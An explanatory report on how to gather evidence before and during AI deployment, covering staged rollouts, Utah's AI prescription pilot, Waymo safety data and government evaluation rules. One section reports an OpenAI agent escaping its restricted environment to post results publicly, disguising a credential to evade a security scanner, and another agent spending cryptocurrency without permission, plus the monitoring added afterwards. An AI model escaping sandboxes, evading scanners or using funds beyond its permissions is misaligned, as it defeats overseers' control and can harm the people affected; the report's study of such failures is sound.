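Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed the company's account of GPT-2, a language model that it at first withheld in 2019 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI now attributes that decision to an old belief that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Brundage replied that the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, so the cautious release was itself iterative deployment. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone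 with a concern, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said the method works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, but doubted that OpenAI's releases would always be like that. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected that gradual releases can expose the public to dangerous behaviour before anyone has fixed it, which he called "reckless experimenting on the public".

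Chaudhry's objection is most persuasive when the people at risk never agreed to use the system, like the retailer's customers, and less persuasive when the system is released only to a few informed volunteers. Trager's objection is a factual claim about how much changes between models, and OpenAI has since published a relevant case.

### Whether use reveals the harm

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal release of a model designed to work alone for long periods. During that release, OpenAI saw failures that the existing tests had missed. In one case, the agent was told to post results only to an internal messaging channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website. In another, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

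OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the model's training. It also added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions, because steps that each seem acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

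This supports Gans's assumption that some harms are discovered only in use, and shows that even a limited deployment can have irreversible effects. OpenAI quickly took down the public post, but other people had already copied the method into their own work. Little harm resulted because the post contained only a better way of training a small language model. Posting a customer database would have done more harm.

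But using an agent reveals a harm only if somebody notices it. When OpenAI published this account on 20 July, it had not yet discovered that in June one of its agents had used money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission.

Missed harms weaken the case for fast deployment. Suppose that in Gans's reversible example, even full adoption reveals harm only half the time. Full adoption is then worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below about 0.30, down from 0.39. That is not far above the limit of 0.25 that applies when nobody learns anything.

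### Whether the lessons survive a new model

Gans's model also assumes that the AI stays the same from the first period to the second, but agents often change. OpenAI's earlier models usually gave up when their restricted environment blocked them, while the new one kept looking for weaknesses. Anyone who had concluded from years of use that agents stop at such barriers would have been wrong as soon as the model changed, which is the problem Trager described.

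Some lessons from deployment last longer than others. A record of good behaviour applies mainly to the model that produced it. A test built from a past failure stays useful because the firm can run it on the next model, though a pass is no evidence that the model avoids new kinds of failure. Limits in ordinary software, such as a refund cap in the payment system, can remain in place whichever model the agent uses.

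If there is an even chance that an update makes the first period's lessons worthless, the cutoff in the reversible example falls from 0.39 to about 0.33. If the firm also misses half of the harms that occur during use, the cutoff falls to about 0.28, which leaves only about a quarter of the 0.14 that learning had added. Both one-half figures are invented, but a firm could estimate its own from how many past problems it found late and how many of its old tests still catch anything.

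### Whether a small pilot teaches as much as full use

In Gans's model, a pilot with 1% of users has a 1% chance of revealing harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes instead that the first users add the most to the chance of learning. If k people are enough to learn for certain, a pilot with n people has a chance of learning of (n/k)^a, where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, a pilot with 1% of the necessary people has a 10% chance of learning, and one with 25% has a 50% chance.

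One paper concludes that when uncertainty is large, a regulator should require a limited test and then either approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. In the paper's model, making developers pay for the harm they cause works less well, because overly optimistic developers expect to pay very little. The paper cites Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited release. Through that project, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks first.

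Their treatment of irreversible releases is less useful. They model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so a pilot has no value and the regulator allows any release with a positive expected benefit. In practice, a government that can't undo a release can often still stop it from spreading. Partial adoption is worthwhile in Gans's version because of this possibility.

The size of the pilot can matter more than anything else in these models. If Gans's irreversible example at μ = 0.20 is changed so that a tiny pilot is certain to reveal any harm, the best plan is to run the pilot and let everyone else wait for the result. This plan is worth 0.72, compared with 0.43 for starting with 69% of users.

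Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how often the failure occurs. By the rule of three, a pilot of 300 cases will probably reveal a failure that occurs in 1 in 100 cases, and more cases add little. If an agent fails in 1 in a million cases, the chance of seeing a failure is about 0.1% in 1,000 cases and about 10% in 100,000. For failures that rare, the chance of seeing one grows almost in proportion to use, as Gans assumes.

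Driverless cars have the same difficulty. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculated that 100 cars would have to drive day and night for more than 12 years without a death to demonstrate their safety. With 10,000 cars, it would take six weeks. She concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test.

Small pilots can't reveal harms that exist only at scale, such as many shops' agents failing together. Waiting won't reveal them either, so a government that wants to know about them has to let use grow while watching for them.

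Wide use therefore adds the most evidence about failures that are rare or appear only at scale. These include the failures that do the most damage when they happen. The retailer would find out that its agent can leak the customer database only after the agent had leaked it. Learning from wide use would be reasonable if limits on the agent's permissions kept the damage small, someone was checking for failures, and the limits stayed in place when the model changed.

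## How can a rollout be staged so that it produces evidence?

A staged rollout expands an agent's use in steps, with a review or test between them. A firm can go from 1% of its customers to 10% and then to everyone without learning much if it hasn't decided what would count as a bad result or kept any customers on the old system for comparison.

### What each stage needs

Suppose the retailer starts by giving its refund agent 10% of requests. It should choose those requests at random and leave the rest to the clerks as a comparison group. It should also keep giving some requests to the clerks in later stages, which Alibaba didn't do.

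Before the agent handles its first request, the retailer should write down what it will measure and which results would let the agent move to the next stage. In the worked example, the agent no longer paid for itself in its first year if it got 6% of refunds wrong, so the retailer might require an error rate of 4% or lower.

The organization also needs a rule for stopping the agent. Suppose it decides to stop if 20 or more of the first 500 refunds are wrong. An agent with the expected error rate of 2% would make about ten errors and have less than a 1% chance of reaching 20. An agent with an error rate of 6% would have about a 98% chance of reaching 20. A single severe failure should also stop the agent, whatever the overall error rate.

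The retailer can look for harm every day, but it should decide in advance when it will judge success. If it tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points in the rollout, using the usual 5% significance level each time, an agent that makes no difference has about a 14% chance of appearing to make one.

Someone who doesn't benefit if the agent passes should grade a sample of the refunds without knowing whether the agent or a clerk handled each one. Maintainers judged code this way for METR.

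The retailer has to be able to withdraw the agent. For that, it needs enough clerks to take the requests back and a record of every customer the agent dealt with, so that it can correct old mistakes. It could switch the agent off for a day every few months to check that the clerks can handle the requests.

When the developer changes the model, the agent should go back at least one stage. But if each stage takes three months and the model changes every four, the agent may never get past the second stage. The retailer could make the early stages short enough to repeat, or ask the developer to keep the old version available for a year.

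### The stepped-wedge design

Managers often want to give an agent to every site eventually. In a stepped-wedge trial, the sites start at different times, in random order, and those that start late serve as controls for those that start early. If the retailer had four regional refund desks, for example, it could draw lots to decide the order in which they start.

| Desk | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
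|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clerks | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| B | Clerks | Clerks | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| C | Clerks | Clerks | Clerks | Agent | Agent |
| D | Clerks | Clerks | Clerks | Clerks | Agent |

In month 1, 10% of customers complain at every desk. By month 3 the figure is 7% at desks A and B, which have the agent, and 8% at C and D, which don't yet. The rate has fallen by two percentage points even without the agent, perhaps because the Christmas rush ended, so the agent's effect is one point. Comparing A and B only with their own past would put it at three. The full analysis repeats the comparison between desks for each month in which some have the agent and others don't. Month 5 adds little because every desk has the agent by then.

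Staff can accept this design more easily than a trial that denies half of them the agent throughout, which was part of the problem in METR's second study of programmers. But with only four desks, a single event, such as a good manager leaving desk C in month 3, could produce a difference of one point. The agent's effect may also grow as clerks get used to it, so its first month at desk C may look worse than its third month at desk A, even if the two desks are equally good.

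A stepped wedge with fixed dates has a more serious problem, because the agent can reach the next desk before anyone has examined the results from the last one. The retailer can avoid this by drawing lots for the order of the desks but starting each one only once the previous desk has met its pass marks. It also has to be willing to stop the rollout at desk B if the results there fall short.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

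Utah has run one of the most closely documented staged rollouts of an AI agent. The agent, from the health technology company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current prescription. The system checks the prescription against a national record, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't issue a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

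Utah law normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals. In October 2025, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement with Doctronic that waived enforcement for 12 months. The signed version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, and it sets out three phases. The last column of the table applies the rule of three and assumes that doctors would recognise every serious error.

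| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Upper limit on the serious-error rate if they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24%, counting both phases |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

Press accounts of phase two disagree. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and HLTH (2026) describe it as a check of 10% of cases. The agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000 patients' renewals, and KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) likewise describes doctors reviewing decisions after the fact. The difference matters because finding no serious errors in a 10% sample of 1,000 patients would rule out only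 serious-error rates above about 3%. The office can amend the plan in writing, so doctors may eventually follow a different plan from the published one.

Descriptions of phase one also differ. A state spokesperson has said it covers the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The drug list has at least nine classes, so doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions. This version is better because 250 safe renewals of hay fever tablets would provide no evidence about the safety of renewing blood thinners.

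### The first results

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

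A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a second opinion on only the disputed cases can raise the score but not lower it. If each doctor had objected to 9% of renewals at random, both would have objected to only 0.8%, giving a score of about 99%. In Utah, both questioned about 3%, so at least some of the objections probably reflected real gaps in the information the system had gathered.

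A fairer check would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That would be a much better result than the 97%, but the slides give no figures.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and Doctronic needs good results to reach the next phase. The doctors may still have been scrupulous, and a company has reasons to find problems before its system acts alone. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should have been in place before the first patient.

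Checking whether the doctor and the system agree also misses some of the most important errors, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that her kidneys were failing, both could approve a dangerous renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the national prescription record lacks the laboratory results and clinical notes that would reveal such a problem, and that these results and notes are most useful for long-term conditions, which the pilot mainly covers.

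The same memo argues that ordinary renewals aren't much better informed. Busy clinics often approve them in batches, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a doctor's permission. Ordinary renewals are the right comparison, but the office has no figures on how carefully doctors normally review them. It could have obtained some by mixing ordinary renewals with the system's and asking outside doctors to judge them without knowing which were which.

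### What the agreement leaves open

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often it agrees with doctors, but sets no minimum scores. Utah did set them in a later agreement with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce's fact sheet on that pilot lists a required agreement rate above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000.

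Legion passes only if doctors disagree with it on at most four of 250 requests. A system that doctors agree with 99% of the time in the long run would have about an 89% chance of passing, compared with 13% for one at 97%. Doctronic would have failed this test on either of its figures, though Legion's medicines differ and its agreement rate may not be measured in the same way. Utah could still decide that 91% is good enough for Doctronic, but it would be setting that standard after seeing the result.

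Either the office or Doctronic can end the pilot agreement at any time, for any reason, and patients can still renew prescriptions through a doctor. To stop the pilot because of harm, however, someone has to notice the harm. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient whose renewed medicine puts her in hospital six weeks later may never tell the company. Comparing users' hospital records with those of similar patients would find more of these cases.

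The count of reviewed patients also doesn't restart when Doctronic changes its system. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors had found it overly cautious. That might well help patients, but the first 250 reviews would then partly reflect an older version of the system. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, warning that companies may change a tool significantly after adoption, with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

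There is also no good evidence of benefit yet. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed round-the-clock service and help in several languages as possible advantages, based only on anecdotes. The office had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. Establishing safety first is sensible, but before the system becomes common, the state needs to record how long patients wait and how often they run out of medicine.

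Utah could run a stepped-wedge trial, opening the service to its 29 counties in random order and comparing everyone with an eligible prescription in counties with and without it, whether or not they used Doctronic. This would avoid the bias from comparing users with non-users, since people who choose an AI doctor may be unusually healthy or unusually short of care. The trial would need many users, though. If 1% of eligible patients used the service, the average effect across all eligible patients in a county would be a hundredth of the effect on users.

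### The medical board's call for a halt

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, since a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect. They also argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment can spend years on the wrong treatment.

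The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the office could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also objects that the board wrote its letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at its May meeting (Utah Medical Board minutes, 2026).

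The state had the better argument about suspension, because a halt while doctors approve every renewal would prevent little harm and would stop the collection of evidence. The board's objections apply mainly to the later phases, when a patient may have taken the medicine before a doctor sees the case. The American College of Physicians made that distinction in June, when it objected to AI approving renewals without a doctor's review at the time. The board was right about consultation, because a board that sees the plan first can ask for pass marks before anyone knows the results. One member complained in June that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this" (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

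The criticism did change the pilot. In the May memo, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of a blood thinner. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice. The memo describes the original list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes laboratory checks for several drugs on the list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised these concerns in public. These outside experts found the problem by reading the list, without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

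About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one and the office had set up a joint working group with the board. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* nevertheless advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", authority that would come only in the later phases. The slow progress is reassuring in that nobody has rushed the system through, but the pilot's term was a poor match for a three-phase plan. The original 12 months ended in October, and only one extension of up to a year was allowed. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October.

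Utah has meanwhile widened the programme with three more pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, more refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These pilots could eventually provide treatment without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal because no doctor has already chosen the drug, so Doctronic's results provide little evidence about first prescriptions. The state announced these pilots together with outside evaluators, which is an improvement (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

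### Driverless cars and the miles they need

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any autonomous system that can kill people. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that such cars are safe. The death rate for American drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

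That is the easiest version of the test, because a fleet that has fatal crashes needs many more miles to measure its fatality rate. Estimating that rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, since the margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the human fatality rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, which would take 100 cars 400 years of driving day and night.

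Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so developers can gather evidence about them in about 3.9 million miles instead of 275 million. This gives them good reason to compare injury crashes first, as long as nobody assumes that deaths will follow the same pattern.

The driverless taxi company Waymo has now driven far enough for a solid comparison with human drivers on injury crashes. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At the human death rate in RAND's calculation, a fleet would have about three deaths over that distance, too few for a firm conclusion about deaths.

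Nobody randomly assigned journeys to Waymo or to a human driver, so the result depends on how the company built its comparison group. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) described the method for an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles. They divided the number of police-reported human crashes in the areas where Waymo operates by official estimates of the miles driven there. They counted only ordinary passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drove most. Without this weighting, Waymo could look worse than it is just because it operates in busy city centres.

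They also corrected for crashes that people never report to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal regulator, so leaving out the correction would be unfair to its cars. But the correction is an estimate, and it raises the human crash rate by almost half. If the 2026 analysis used the same figure, dropping it would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. The cars would still be much safer than the average driver in the same places. Waymo did the analysis, but its crash reports are public, so outsiders can check much of it.

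### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to the same Fortune article, several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year.

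The ban is compatible with the 82% figure. An average over hundreds of millions of miles mostly measures ordinary driving, and a car can be excellent at that and still bad at something rare. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and driverless cars have 0.72, which is 82% fewer. Now suppose that one mile in 100,000 involves a closed road or a police officer directing traffic, and that on those miles the driverless car is 100 times as dangerous as a human. This would add only 0.004 crashes per million miles, so the cars would still have about 82% fewer crashes overall, and nobody could find the problem by looking at the total.

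The incidents in California wouldn't have appeared in the total, because nobody was hurt. A crash count treats a car that drives into an empty construction site as a success, although the next site might have people working in it. Several cars made the same mistake, as one would expect from vehicles that share software. A staged rollout should therefore count warning signs, such as disobeying a police officer or entering a closed road, as well as injuries.

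Freeways also needed a separate stage. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, after years on city streets, and the 2025 method excluded freeways from the comparison. Speeds are higher on freeways, and although stopping in a lane is often the safe choice in a city, it can be deadly on a freeway. A car's record on city streets is some evidence of how it will do on freeways, but it can't replace a separate comparison with human drivers there.

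A week after the freeway ban, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets. California was able to withdraw the cars from the roads where it had doubts and keep them where the evidence was good, which is easier when each setting has been a separate stage. The ban could still do the harm that *The Enemy of Good* warned about, because if Waymo's cars are also safer than people on freeways, some passengers will now make the same journeys with more dangerous human drivers. But the evidence for that advantage is weaker on freeways than on city streets.

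Developers can also stage rare situations, such as road closures and police signals, on a test track instead of waiting for them in traffic. Utah could do something similar in phase three by having doctors review every blood thinner renewal and a smaller share of the renewals for hay fever tablets. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, a random sample of 100 would include about two of them, so doctors would learn far more about dangerous errors by targeting the same number of reviews this way.

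## What evidence do governments require now?

No federal AI law in the United States requires a retailer to produce evidence before it gives a refund agent to all its customers. Governments have concentrated on their own agencies, uses they consider high-risk, and the developers of the most powerful models. Most of their rules cover only risk management. The US government's rules for its own agencies also cover benefits, but an agency can satisfy them with a forecast of the benefits.

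### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. Its current memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), directs agencies to adopt AI faster but sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agent that decides who gets a disability payment would count even if an official had the final say, but one that sorts an office's email probably wouldn't. National security systems and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

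Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and identify the expected benefits. If the seller won't share the model, the agency can query the model and study the answers, or give the seller test data and get the results back. Querying the model is safer because a seller that runs the test itself could tune the model to it.

The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, summarises direct costs and expected savings, and covers the effects of both using the AI and not using it. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

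This is close to a cost-benefit assessment, and it uses the right baseline. But the agency can support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis" alone, and the memo doesn't set a minimum result. It also doesn't define direct costs, so in the refund example an analyst could leave out the $1.00 spent checking each case and put the first-year benefit at $260,000 instead of $160,000. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments but doesn't have to act on them.

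Agencies must reassess a system after a "significant modification", meaning a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. But when a developer replaces an agent's model, the agency may not know whether the change is significant until it tests the new version.

Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the agency's Chief AI Officer has certified them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency still applies the minimum practices "where practicable". Some exemption makes sense because an agency can't study real use without allowing some. But "where practicable" lets the agency largely decide how much testing and monitoring a pilot needs, and the exemption could cover a lot of use. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 41% of federal agencies were running small pilots and 16% were scaling AI up.

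The Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with a long backlog might argue that any delay for testing is such an impediment. The officer has to recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. But the officer's job also includes promoting AI adoption, so an outsider might be a better judge of whether the agency can skip a test.

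Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Outsiders will find compliance hard to check, because the memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to publish summaries of their waivers but not their impact assessments. Ho and colleagues describe how an inspector general found in January 2025 that the Department of Homeland Security had appointed a Chief AI Officer and set up working groups but had no plan for carrying out its AI strategy. That finding gives some reason for doubt, though it predates the memo and so doesn't measure compliance with it.

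### Whether older US laws already support continuing evaluation

Ho and colleagues at Stanford University argue that federal law already authorizes agencies to evaluate AI much better than they do now. They begin with the four usual ways to assess AI: benchmarks, red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), impact assessments and audits. None can show that an AI system caused a result, because none has a control group. A benchmark may show that a medical AI identifies the right patients for a treatment, and an audit may show that it works as designed, but patients may be no healthier if their doctors ignore the AI.

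Different methods can also give different results for the same system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, ran a pilot in which testers used seven AI applications and experts then rated the records. For one application, testers rated the risk of invalid output at 5.0 out of 10, while the experts rated it at 3.6. For another, the experts gave 3.5 and the red team gave 2.2.

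Ho and colleagues would therefore add randomised trials, quality assurance and regular performance measurement. They find support for these in three bodies of law that weren't written with AI in mind:

- The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results against them and explain shortfalls.
- The Evidence Act requires agencies to plan what they need to learn and how they will evaluate their programmes.
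- Procurement law ties government purchases to testing and performance.

Procurement rules may have the most immediate effect. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence banning any "test or review" of the AI product it covered. The school got the clause removed at the last minute. A federal agency that accepted such a clause for a high-stakes system would conflict with OMB's purchasing rules, which require it to keep the ability to test. A retailer has no such protection, so it should read its contract before planning a trial of its refund agent.

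Laws passed by Congress are also harder to remove than memos. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memo that was about a year old. It kept most of the testing requirements, but the next administration could drop them.

Agencies have complied weakly with the older laws. Under the 1993 Act, many learned to set goals they knew they could meet. OMB had to review their plans while its own management staff was shrinking, and later surveys found that only a minority of federal programmes had been evaluated recently. The Act also lets agencies choose measures separately, which can hide trade-offs. For example, the Social Security Administration aims to process initial disability claims in 215 days, relying partly on automation. Its accuracy measures cover overpayments and underpayments across whole programmes, but include little on the errors of the automated tools. If a tool sped up decisions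 by wrongly rejecting more people, the agency could still meet its target.

So the argument is persuasive about what agencies are allowed to do, but less so about what they will do. An official probably doesn't need a new law to run a randomised trial of an AI agent, but one who doesn't want to run a trial can comply with the 1993 Act by choosing an easy target. Ho and colleagues accept that these laws have so far done little to shape how agencies evaluate AI, and they see independence and funding as the main problems. The laws also don't bind private firms, although firms could copy the methods.

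### Australia's and Singapore's rules for agents

M-25-21 covers all kinds of AI, whereas the Australian Government has published evaluation requirements specifically for agents, in an addendum to its technical standard for AI in government. Agencies must test how an agent handles unexpected inputs, whether it stays within its permissions, and how often it completes its tasks. They must also test whether it picks the right tool, gives the tool accurate information, and stores and retrieves memories correctly.

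This level of detail is useful because a tester who checks each tool call can find out where an error began. For example, a refund agent might choose the correct payment system but enter the wrong amount. The addendum also requires periodic retesting. It is less convincing when it lists an agent's evaluation of its own output among the tests. Self-evaluation may catch careless errors, but an agent that has misunderstood a customer's message may well misunderstand it again when it checks its work.

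The addendum doesn't set a minimum success rate, so an agency could measure a 60% success rate and continue using the agent. Its evaluation requirements include the cost of each tool but not the cost of the people supervising the agent, and they don't call for a comparison with the existing process. They also don't name an outside checker or a penalty. The addendum says only that agencies using agents "should" follow the standard, so requirements worded with "must" are weaker than they look.

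Singapore's framework has a wider audience but no legal force. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 for any organisation that deploys agents. The framework recommends that organisations choose suitable uses and limit an agent's access to tools and data before deployment, and decide which actions need a person's approval. It also recommends testing whether the agent completes whole tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly, then rolling it out gradually and continuing to monitor it.

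That advice fits the evidence on agents well. But the organisation checks its own work and doesn't have to show anyone the results. The framework covers how to deploy agents responsibly and doesn't require organisations to show that the agents improve anything. A retailer could use it as a checklist or ignore it, though a retailer that ignored it would still be liable under ordinary law for the harm its agent did.

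### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring evidence from private companies, though the EU has postponed most of its high-risk duties until December 2027. The duties depend on what a system is for. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, deciding who gets loans or public benefits, and running critical infrastructure. AI used as a safety component in certain products, such as machinery, is also high-risk.

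The EU AI Act doesn't name AI agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. An agent that screens job applicants will generally count as high-risk. One that pays refunds for a shop generally won't, so the shop only has to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same product can book meeting rooms and rank job applicants. If a company uses an agent that wasn't high-risk to rank applicants, the company can take on the legal duties of the system's provider. It is less clear what happens if a manager asks an agent to "help fill this vacancy" and the agent decides by itself to rank the applicants. The Act is written for systems whose purpose somebody chose in advance, but agents are useful partly because nobody has to specify every step.

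Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must identify the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, use suitable data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Setting thresholds in advance is good practice, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic did not include any. But the provider chooses the thresholds, so it could choose ones that are easy to meet.

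In most high-risk areas, the provider also checks its own compliance. An outside body does the check mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed an outside inspection. The provider must repeat the process after a substantial modification. Authorities can order a company to fix or withdraw a system that doesn't comply, and can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million.

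Public bodies and some private users, such as banks that check creditworthiness, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. They must describe who could be affected, how those people could be harmed, and what will happen if they are.

None of these rules requires anyone to show that the system is better than what it replaces. A recruitment agent that is accurate but saves no time and finds no better staff could comply with all of them. There is a reasonable case for not requiring this evidence, since a company that buys a useless agent mostly wastes its own money. The case is weaker when a public body buys the agent, or when its mistakes harm job applicants and they get nothing in return.

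### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The six are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. The Accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

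1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

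The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

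The auditor's task is also narrow. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the Accord asks for an assessment of whether the controls "are operating as intended". A company could therefore pass with a monitor that catches one break-in in ten, if that is all it intended the monitor to catch. The result would be informative only if the minimum standards were demanding, and the companies are setting those standards themselves.

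The Accord also does not define who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, so two developers could both comply with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped to design the controls it examines. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. She sensibly advises buyers to find out who did the assessment, which safeguards they examined and what they left out.

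A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The text allows for later legislation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the Accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

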